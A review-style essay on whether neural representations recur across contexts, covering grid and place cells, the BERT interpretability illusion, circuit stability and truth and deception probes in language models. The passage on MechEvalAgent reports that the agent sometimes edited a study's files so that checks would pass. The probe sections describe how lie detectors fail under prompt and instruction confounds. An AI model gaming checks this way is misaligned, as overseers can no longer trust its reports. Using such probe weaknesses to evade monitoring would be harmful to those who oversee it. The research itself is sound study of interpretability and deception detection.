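The second enclosure had different walls, floor, light and smell, but the tone, shock and blink stayed the same, so a pattern that tracked any of those three would have transferred just as well. Shan, Lubenov and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial tuning and brain state account for dorsal hippocampal CA1 activity*, recorded CA1 during the same kind of conditioning and concluded that CA1's main neurons are all place cells, which do not respond to the tone while the animal is moving. They attributed the apparent responses to location and to changes in brain state. A tone that makes a rat alert presumably does so in either enclosure, so a pattern that reflected alertness could transfer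 too. In the lateral entorhinal cortex, by contrast, *Phasic and tonic neuron ensemble codes for stimulus-environment conjunctions* reports that some neurons' responses to the tone depended on which room the rat was in.

In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022) varied the physical details of the task itself. Their mice poked a starting port and then chose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward. Once a mouse had settled on the better port, the odds reversed. The experimenters then moved the ports, so that a port could change roles and a role could move to a different port. Among 556 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of four mice, the same cells tended to represent the same events in every layout. Among 345 CA1 neurons in three other mice, the events were still decodable, but the cells that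 represented them changed more. A hippocampal task code may therefore persist when the wallpaper and lighting change but not when the task takes a new form.

The June 2025 revision of *A universal hippocampal memory code across animals and environments* keeps the main claim and uses the phrase "a shared neural syntax for associative learning".

### Grid cells move together

Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. If **a** and **b** are the two steps that generate the lattice, the fields of cell i lie at

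$$x = \varphi_i + m\,\mathbf a + n\,\mathbf b$$

for all whole numbers m and n. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells have nearly the same **a** and **b** and differ in φᵢ, which fixes where the lattice sits.

Fyhn, Hafting and colleagues (2007), in *Hippocampal remapping and grid realignment in entorhinal cortex*, recorded place cells and grid cells in rats as the surroundings changed. Whenever the place cells remapped completely, the grid fields shifted and could also rotate, and neighbouring grid cells did this in concert. Write the change as a rotation R followed by a shift s. Each φᵢ becomes Rφᵢ + s, and the offset between two cells becomes

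$$(R\varphi_1+s)-(R\varphi_2+s)=R(\varphi_1-\varphi_2)$$

A shift common to two grid cells doesn't change the offset between their fields, and a rotation of the lattice turns the offset by the same angle. Suppose that one cell's fields lie 10 cm east of another's. If the lattice shifts by 17 cm and turns by 30° in the next room, the fields will still be 10 cm apart, in a direction 30° from east. The lattice structure alone doesn't guarantee this, because each cell could have kept its spacing and shifted by its own amount, the grid-cell equivalent of what place cells do.

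Yoon, Buice and colleagues (2013), in *Specific evidence of low-dimensional continuous attractor dynamics in grid cells*, tested the idea harder with recordings from rats in unfamiliar enclosures and in familiar ones that experimenters had stretched or squeezed. Such changes distort the lattice, but the relations between pairs of cells changed less than the firing patterns of single cells.

A little algebra separates what the two kinds of cell preserve. Let M be a table of firing rates with a row for each place and a column for each cell. MMᵀ then compares places with places, and MᵀM compares cells with cells. If all the grid fields shift together, the rows of M change order (ignoring the edges of the room). Call this reordering P. Since PᵀP is the identity,

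$$(PM)^\top(PM)=M^\top M$$

and the relations between cells stay the same. A remapping that reassigned the place fields among the cells at random would reorder the columns instead. It would change which cells fire together but leave MMᵀ alone, so that nearby places would still have similar activity. Pettersen, Rogge and Lepperød (2024), in *Learning Place Cell Representations and Context-Dependent Remapping*, show this in an artificial network trained to represent nearby places similarly and distant places differently. Reordering its units, or applying any other rotation or reflection Q to their joint activity, gave a new map with little resemblance to the old one, and the network's training objective was satisfied exactly as well as before, because QQᵀ is also the identity.

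The claim that the geometry is the same in both rooms can be very weak. Any two good maps of square boxes will have similar place-by-place geometry because the boxes are alike.

Place cells may also keep some of their relations to one another across rooms. Jain and Elliott (2020), in *Correlation Across Environments Encoded by Hippocampal Place Cells*, reanalysed the recordings from the 11 rooms by correlating every pair of cells within each room and comparing the resulting tables. Tables from different rooms were about as similar as those from repeated visits to one room (p = 0.67 for the difference). This similarity might reflect fixed connections between cells, but with so few active cells, a real difference could easily go undetected. Their control compared different rats and found negligible similarity, but that result was inevitable because the cells of different rats do not correspond.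 Sorting errors could also contribute, since two cells whose spikes are partly mixed up will look correlated in every room.

### A torus, awake and asleep

When a rat moves one full lattice step along **a** or **b**, every grid cell in the module returns to its starting activity. The population's activity therefore depends only on where the rat is within one tile of the lattice, and leaving the tile on one side is equivalent to entering it on the opposite side. Gluing both pairs of opposite sides together gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

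For *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded many hundreds of grid cells in three rats with dense silicon probes. They treated the activity at each moment as a point and used a method that counts holes in the resulting cloud of points. The activity of the grid-cell modules had two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, as a torus does. The torus appeared while the rats explored an open box, while they ran on a wheel-shaped track, and during sleep.

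The torus in the open box is the least surprising of these results, because the joint activity of any large set of cells with a common lattice will trace out a torus as the rat moves, even if each cell's fields have shifted independently since the last room. The more informative result is that individual cells kept their positions on the torus from one environment to the other. This is the population version of the preserved offsets.

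Recordings from sleeping rats rule out another explanation, that shared landmarks impose this structure from moment to moment. A sleeping rat isn't walking across a floor and receives little information about the room, yet the cells still fired in the combinations that the torus allows. This points to a constraint within the circuit, probably in the connections between the cells. In the leading account, the continuous attractor model, grid cells with similar offsets support each other's activity and suppress the rest, so only certain joint patterns are stable. Signals about the rat's own movement shift the activity from one stable pattern to the next. The recordings do not show exactly where the constraint arises, since the grid cells could inherit it from an area that supplies their input.

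### Does the animal navigate by it?

The proposed use for grid cells is path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as when walking through a dark room. Their rigid internal structure suits them to this because the same update works in every room. But a circuit can have such a structure without any later stage using it to navigate, so testing whether animals depend on grid cells requires an intervention.

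Gil, Ancau and colleagues (2018), in *Impaired path integration in mice with disrupted grid cell firing*, genetically removed the NMDA receptor, which responds to the signalling chemical glutamate, from the region that includes the medial entorhinal cortex. Grid firing deteriorated and the mice became worse at path integration. The activity of the other spatially tuned cells in the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus was unaffected.

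That check matters because earlier methods were much less selective. In 2011, two groups, led by Mark Brandon and by Julie Koenig, temporarily silenced the medial septum, which helps generate theta, a rhythm of several cycles per second, and the grid pattern broke down. But theta also runs through the hippocampus, so if a rat then misjudges how far it has run, the disrupted grid cells are only one possible cause.

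The objection applies to the mice too, though less strongly. NMDA receptors help neurons adjust the strength of their connections, and the deletion was not confined to grid cells. A neighbouring cell with normal spatial tuning can still learn or time its firing abnormally. The earlier calculation, which used invented probabilities, assumed only a 5% chance that side effects would produce the same result. If damage to other cells would impair path integration 40% of the time, a positive result would raise the probability of causal encoding to 0.66 instead of 0.94.

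A more specific intervention would leave the cells working but shift their joint activity a known distance around the torus. If the animal navigates by the grid code, it should then misjudge its position in a predictable direction and amount. General damage to the circuit would be unlikely to cause the same error.

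## Findings that change with the data: a neuron in BERT and circuits in language models

A trained language model, unlike a rat's brain, can stay exactly the same from one dataset to the next, so an interpretation of one of its neurons that fits one set of sentences but fails on another is wrong or too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a well-known case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They tried to work out what single neurons in BERT's final layer respond to by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most.

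Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a collection of online novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who read only one of these lists would have been confident about what the neuron responds to, but their account would have depended on which list they read.

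### Random directions look just as meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 164,246 sentences from Quora, 58,645 from the question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 from the novels. BERT's final layer gives each sentence 768 activations. The researchers ranked the sentences by the activation of a randomly chosen neuron or by their score along a random direction in the layer. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

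| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The middle row most weakens the case for judging a neuron's meaning by its top sentences. The top sentences for a random direction looked as meaningful as those for a neuron, even though training is very unlikely to have singled out that direction for a concept. In the earlier Bayesian terms, a readable pattern has almost the same probability whether the direction is special or arbitrary, so finding one is almost no evidence that the direction is special. BERT's neurons may still be meaningful, but you can't tell a meaningful one from an arbitrary one by reading ten sentences. The patterns also changed with the data, and a neuron had 2.5 distinct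 patterns on average across the four datasets.

### How ten sentences can agree by accident

BERT gives similar activations to sentences on similar subjects, which is enough to make the highest-scoring sentences along a random direction look coherent. Suppose that a dataset covers 100 topics with 1,000 sentences each. Along some random direction, the topics' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.3 around its average. The highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 and the next about 2.15. Ten sentences from the highest-scoring topic then score above 3.2, compared with an average of about 0.25 from the second. The top ten sentences therefore share a topic, though the direction has no special connection to it. In another dataset with other topics, a different topic will have the highest average.

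The four datasets do differ in this way, since a linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset most sentences came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether the top sentences were as similar to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a readable pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are so close to zero that clustering may be only part of the explanation.

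Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear in the layer:

- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.
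- A dataset-level concept has such a direction, but only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A global concept becomes more common along its direction from any starting point.

Only a global concept's direction should recur on any new set of inputs. To look for such directions, the researchers used 915 common words and punctuation marks as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. If the groups were in random order, this would happen 1.7% of the time. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.6% showed the same trend in all four datasets.

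That is still about 25 times as many as we would expect if the trends in the four datasets were unrelated (the product of the separate rates is 0.06%). Some directions in BERT therefore recur, and the illusion is not a reason to stop looking for them. The words that most often showed a trend in all four datasets were items such as the quotation mark, "can" and "is", rather than words related to a topic such as songs.

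Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, may avoid the illusion. They drew examples from the Pile, a mixture of books, code, academic writing and other text, and the top examples for every case they examined came from at least two of its parts. They also chose neurons whose outgoing weights promote one particular next word. This second defence is stronger because outgoing weights don't depend on which sentences a researcher collects. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

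### Circuits depend on the sample too

A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that researchers say carries out a task. One standard task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to continue "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The smallest version of GPT-2, as usually drawn, has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Researchers look for a small subset of these that is enough to do the task.

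Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied a common procedure for finding circuits:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that should lead to a different answer.
2. Score every edge by how much the output changes when the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt while the rest of the input stays clean.
3. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
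4. Keep the edges with the highest averages.

Step 2 is an intervention, so this method gives stronger evidence than a list of top sentences. Measuring every edge's effect exactly on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of the model, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. EAP-IG, the main method here, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted prompt.

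An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, even when it is measured exactly by intervention. In the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation of these exact effects was often about half their average. With a simpler gradient estimate, it was often larger than the average. Because a circuit depends on effects averaged over a sample of prompts, those averages can change when the sample does.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have eight edges each and share six, ten edges appear in all, so the index is 0.6, even though each circuit shares three quarters of its edges with the other.

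They varied the data in three ways. They resampled the original dataset 100 times by bootstrap, drawing prompts with replacement so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. For each circuit, they measured the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The first two columns below cover three tasks and are averages over the smallest GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The last two columns leave out one task, subject-verb agreement, to make the comparison fair, because they did not paraphrase its prompts.

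| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error | Jaccard, two tasks | Error, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | – | – | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. This is odd, because a newly generated dataset also contains sampling noise. If nothing else differed, a new dataset should change the circuit about as much as a bootstrap sample does. The error rates also suggest that something else differed. On the task with John and Mary, Llama's circuits were wrong on about two thirds of the prompts with bootstrap samples and on 15% to 22% with new datasets.

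The average error of 0.440 also affects how to interpret the low overlap, because a circuit whose output differs from the model's on almost half of the prompts does not explain the model's behaviour, however much it overlaps with other circuits. In a separate comparison of seven settings of the method, the circuits for the John and Mary task in one version of Llama had only 3 to 12 edges, so changing one or two edges is enough to lower the index sharply.

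The researcher's choices mattered as much as the data. When Méloux and colleagues changed how the method averaged the scores and what it substituted on each edge, they got two circuits for the task with years, one with 28 edges and one with 10. The circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges, an index of 0.086. Both had an error of about 0.2, so the error was no basis for choosing between them.

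The evidence for the reported fall in stability with model size is weak. Under the bootstrap, the index for the John and Mary task was 0.67 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B, but with newly generated datasets it was 0.88 and 0.86. The two models also differ in many ways besides size.

Some of the instability comes from estimation and can be reduced. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method whose circuits changed less between samples than those from EAP-IG, at a similar level of error. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. Méloux and colleagues say that a circuit can be unstable because the sample is small or because the model has several equally good circuits, and that more data removes only the first problem.

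### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a method that guarantees stability in advance. It starts from a dataset that represents a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and any existing algorithm for finding circuits. It deletes each example with probability 0.6, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the components that the algorithm selected in more than 95% of the runs and leaves out the rest, which the algorithm either almost never selected or selected too inconsistently.

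The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Let p be the probability of deletion, τ the share of votes required and r the number of edits. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove every edited example, and the algorithm then receives the same data as it would have without the edits. So the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

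$$r=\left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the defaults for images, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits.

They claim that a certified component stays in the circuit, but the argument above shows only that its share of the votes stays above one half. Suppose the algorithm selects a component whenever the sample contains at least one of six particular photographs, each of which has a 40% chance of being included. The component's share is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, which is high enough to enter the circuit. Removing one of the six photographs lowers its share to 92.2%, and it drops out even though its share is still above one half.

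A greater limitation is that the guarantee can't reveal a confounder shared by all the examples, such as the redness of the apples in the first orchard. If every crocodile in the dataset is lying in water, a component that detects water will pass. Even 59 edits are a much smaller change than moving to a new environment. Anani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is relative to one dataset and one kind of change.

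Certified circuits found on ordinary photographs were also tested in a new environment, ImageNet-A, which is a set of difficult photographs. They were correct 94% of the time, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits. But the full network was correct on only 7% of those photographs, so the circuits' high accuracy can't show that they reproduce what the network does. The test for the crocodile circuit uses only photographs of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

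Two other results are easier to interpret. On the John and Mary task, where the full GPT-2 model was always correct, a certified circuit matched it with 12.9% of the edges, while the uncertified one took 30%. When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again on other sets of photographs, the certified circuits overlapped more with their originals than the uncertified ones did on most of the sets. This refit-and-compare test goes well beyond what the guarantee covers.

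### Different circuits for the same function

Low overlap would not be a problem if the different circuits all performed the same function. Suppose a network answers correctly whenever either of two components, A and B, is working. A circuit through A alone and a circuit through B alone would both reproduce the network's behaviour, though their Jaccard index is 0. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines this situation as two circuits that share few edges and both perform within a small tolerance of the full model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found such circuits in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single edge was indispensable.

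This possibility also complicates the earlier rule for by-products. If a researcher removed only A, B would take over and the network's answers wouldn't change, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use A. Neo and colleagues found that removing an attention head (a component that moves information between words) had only a small effect on the predicted word. They suggest that similar heads may have compensated for its removal.

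A distributed representation can recur even when the edges that produce it differ. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds a direction for changing a model's behaviour by averaging over the features in a circuit. When the procedure was run on two samples, the two sets of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and they changed the model's behaviour by nearly the same amount. This agreement is partly due to the method, since averaging hides differences between edges, but it shows that a claim about a direction can hold across samples even when a claim about particular edges does not.

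The reply works for the claim that a circuit is enough for the task, since several circuits can each be enough, but not for the claim that circuit A alone is how the model does the task if circuit B does it too. The reply also assumes that each circuit works, so it doesn't apply to circuits that get two thirds of the answers wrong.

A transfer test shows whether the differences between circuits matter, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit that failed one. The researchers used differently phrased versions of a task that requires keeping track of which item belongs with which. A circuit found on one version recovered 93% of the model's performance on that version, while a circuit found on another version recovered only 39% of it. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46, meaning that nearly two thirds of their edges were the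 same, so the edges that differed evidently mattered.

High overlap can also mislead. In Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks had Jaccard indices of 0.62 to 1.00 when one method built them from large components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for the John and Mary task were identical. When the circuits were built from individual neurons, the index was at most 0.19 for almost every pair of tasks. If circuits for unrelated tasks have an overlap of 0.8, then the same overlap between circuits found on two datasets for one task is poor evidence of a circuit for that task.

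### Agents that rerun the studies

Few reviewers have time to rerun an interpretability study or try it on new data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) propose giving this work to AI agents. Their system, MechEvalAgent, reads a study's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments, and uses a checklist to assess whether the study is coherent and whether its results can be reproduced and generalised. They applied it to 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. Half of the AI-produced studies tried to replicate known results, and the other half addressed open questions.

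More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures may make the field look worse than it is, because the reproducibility checks include redundant code and blocks that stop with an error, and a study passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of the system.

Some of the individual failures are more serious. One agent-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The reported figure came from only the first 20 examples, which the study did not disclose. In another study, on unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third study claimed strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

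Human experts worked through the same checklist, but they were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them assessed each study. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems they identified and another 51 they had missed. Overall agreement was above 80%. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a study's files so that a check would pass, until the researchers restricted its access.

The checks closest to testing recurrence are the weakest on the checklist. To pass, a finding must hold in at least one example on a new model and for at least one new piece of data, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or data. All the failures on these checks were in studies written by people, which Bai and colleagues attribute partly to code tied to particular models. Sometimes the agent confirmed only a general claim, such as that early layers play a similar role in another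 model, and the human experts did not accept this as evidence that the finding generalised. The song interpretation of neuron 221 could pass the check on new data if the agent took the example from Quora.

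## Truth and other probe directions moved to new datasets

People guessed which variable neuron 221 encodes by reading the sentences that activate it most. In research on truth, the researcher chooses the variable first, collects statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "37 + 15 = 53", and looks for a direction in a language model's activations that separates the two groups.

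The usual procedure records one layer's activations at the statement's last token (a word fragment or punctuation mark), because by then the model has processed the whole statement. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, as in the apple example. The other common way is logistic regression, which looks for the weights w that make

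$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

fit the labels best, where h is a statement's activations and μ is their average over all statements. Unlike the difference of means, it can put less weight on noisy dimensions.

Probes easily get good results within one dataset. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for statements about animals, and the probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on held-out statements. With random weights in the same network, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, so the direction comes from the model's training, not the probe's. But the direction might still track something narrower than truth. A probe trained on statements about cities, for example, could track how often the two place names occur together in text. That would not help with Spanish vocabulary, and it would give the wrong answer for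 "The city of Paris is not in France". Testing on a new topic, negation or question format removes some correlate of this kind, which is why transfer became the main argument that truth directions are real.

### Negated statements

Early results conflicted. Azaria and Mitchell trained small nonlinear classifiers to detect false statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues then explained the failures on negation by adding a second direction.

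A simplified version of their account fits in one line. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

$$h=\mu+\tau g+\tau p\,q$$

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. A researcher who uses only affirmative statements gets 2(g + q) as the difference of means. Among negated statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(g − q), so the gap between their scores is proportional to

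$$(g+q)\cdot(g-q)=|g|^2-|q|^2$$

Transfer succeeds if g is longer than q, fails if they are equally long, and reverses if q is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and g for about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, g and q each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, g dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing.

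This affects how to interpret Bao and colleagues' result, the best-known one linking truth directions to capability. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics, using one layer of each model.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
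| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They infer that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the models, not the probes.

"Generalised" here means only that the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low bar. A score near 0 counts as a failure, although it shows a strong relation with the sign reversed. The choice of layer also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the layer was 12 or 13, close to where g and q are equally long, so |g|² − |q|² would be near zero and could easily be positive for some topics and negative for others. Generalising to four of the six topics is therefore unsurprising, and a later layer might have given all six.

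Llama-2-7B might also have done better at another layer, but there is some evidence against this. When Bao and colleagues measured how far apart true and false statements lay in each layer of that model, they found a clear peak for only one topic, Spanish translations. (Their measure averages over all dimensions, so it could miss a single good direction.)

### A truth variable or a better correlate?

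If truth directions do transfer better in more capable models, a truth variable may be emerging with capability, or the probe may be detecting a correlate of truth that improves with capability. The obvious candidate is likelihood. A better language model predicts text better, and true statements are usually more likely than false ones, so a direction for "this is the expected continuation" would transfer better as models improved. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between truth and what people widely believe.

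Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums with one operation and applied it unchanged to statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. Its average AUROC at layer 25 was 0.96. A topic-specific correlate is unlikely to explain this result, because place names and arithmetic share almost no surface features. But likelihood could still explain it, since correct sums are also more likely continuations than incorrect ones.

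Testing whether a truth probe tracks likelihood requires data in which truth and likelihood disagree. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, created such data by giving Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples of questions answered falsely. For the next question, the model then assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. A probe trained on plain true and false statements still ranked the true answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe does not track likelihood in this model.

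The same probe failed badly on another test. The prompt asked for a sum and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The correct sum was in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the incorrect one was in the right brackets, "[11]". The AUROC was 0.07, so the probe almost always scored the wrong number in the right brackets higher.

von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures to concepts that correlate with truth in the training data, in this case compliance with instructions. That can't be quite right for this probe, because its training data consisted of bare statements about cities and translations, with no instructions to obey. A more likely explanation is that the direction responds to errors in general, including both false statements and misplaced brackets. If so, the model does have a variable that recurs across topics, but "truth" is the wrong name for it. It would also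 help explain why a test made up only of factual statements, however many topics it covered, would not reveal the problem.

Probes also transfer poorly to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these sentences, a probe trained on the same kind of sentence had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had only 0.57. They did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions, so the poor transfer could be due to the model's limited ability to answer them, a change of direction, or both.

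Prompt wording can also change the direction. When "Is the following correct?" came before a statement about a city, the refitted direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes moved from one wording to the other lost accuracy sharply, but only in some layers. In the other layers, comparing refitted directions and testing transfer would have led to different conclusions about the same pair of prompts.

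### Deception probes on new datasets

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model makes a false statement despite having the information to identify it as false. Developers typically train one on honest and dishonest answers, but dishonest answers are hard to get without changing the prompt. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct transferred between geography, science and history, but every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question. As *Rift* acknowledges, the probe could have detected the prompt rather than deception in all three subjects. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk for probes of other concepts, such as ambition and envy, by using the same sentence template for passages with and without the concept.

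Von Klinski and colleagues measured how much the prompt contributes to probes' scores. They had three models answer questions as 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. In the second, both followed the persona prompt. The table gives the AUROC of several probes for Llama 3.3 70B on these tests and on the brackets test.

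| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-played characters with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
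| New probe, including instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All of these probes appear to transfer successfully to a new dataset if we look only at the first column. But two of them fell below chance when the prompts were the same. Two Gemma models showed a similar pattern, often with larger drops.

The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so the probe could learn to distinguish truth from obedience. This partly explains its perfect score on the brackets test. Its score with personas is more impressive because it never trained on them. More confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two other tests of this kind, but its AUROC was 0.17 with the same persona prompt.

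These scores also depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the persona would believe it. A probe for the persona's beliefs would score badly under this definition, even if it measured that variable accurately. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer misleads a user in the same way whatever role the model is playing.

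Ying and colleagues' results on sycophancy are similarly ambiguous. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and to most existing tests of deception. But the AUROC was only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to match the opinion of a user who claimed expertise. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a user who claims to be a mathematician may have taken the opinion as evidence. If so, the new answer isn't a lie, and a truth probe shouldn't flag it.

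A second failure is harder to explain away. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies, because truth now violated the user's expectation. A probe for truth should get nearly all of these labels backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while a probe for violated expectations should get them right. The AUROC was again about 0.55, which suggests the direction mixes truth with violated expectations.

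Training on more varied data often fixes such failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes were fragile when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on a variety of styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Because the test styles were new, this is stronger evidence of recurrence than the success of the joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their datasets. The joint probe's training data included examples from every dataset it was tested on, so its success shows only that some direction works for all of them.

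*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the kind of facts in the training data explained 2.5% of the variation in how well probes did on richer deception datasets, and takes this as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than content. The figure suggests that the subject of the facts hardly matters, but it doesn't establish that the probes detect intent. Probes that detected anything else the training sets had in common would produce the same result.

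### Causal questions and the answers a model gives

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared what a probe can decode with what the model answers. They gave models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They paired each question about whether c causes e with one about whether e causes c. In every model, a linear probe trained on commonsense stories was at least 97% accurate at recovering the direction that the story supported. The models' own answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

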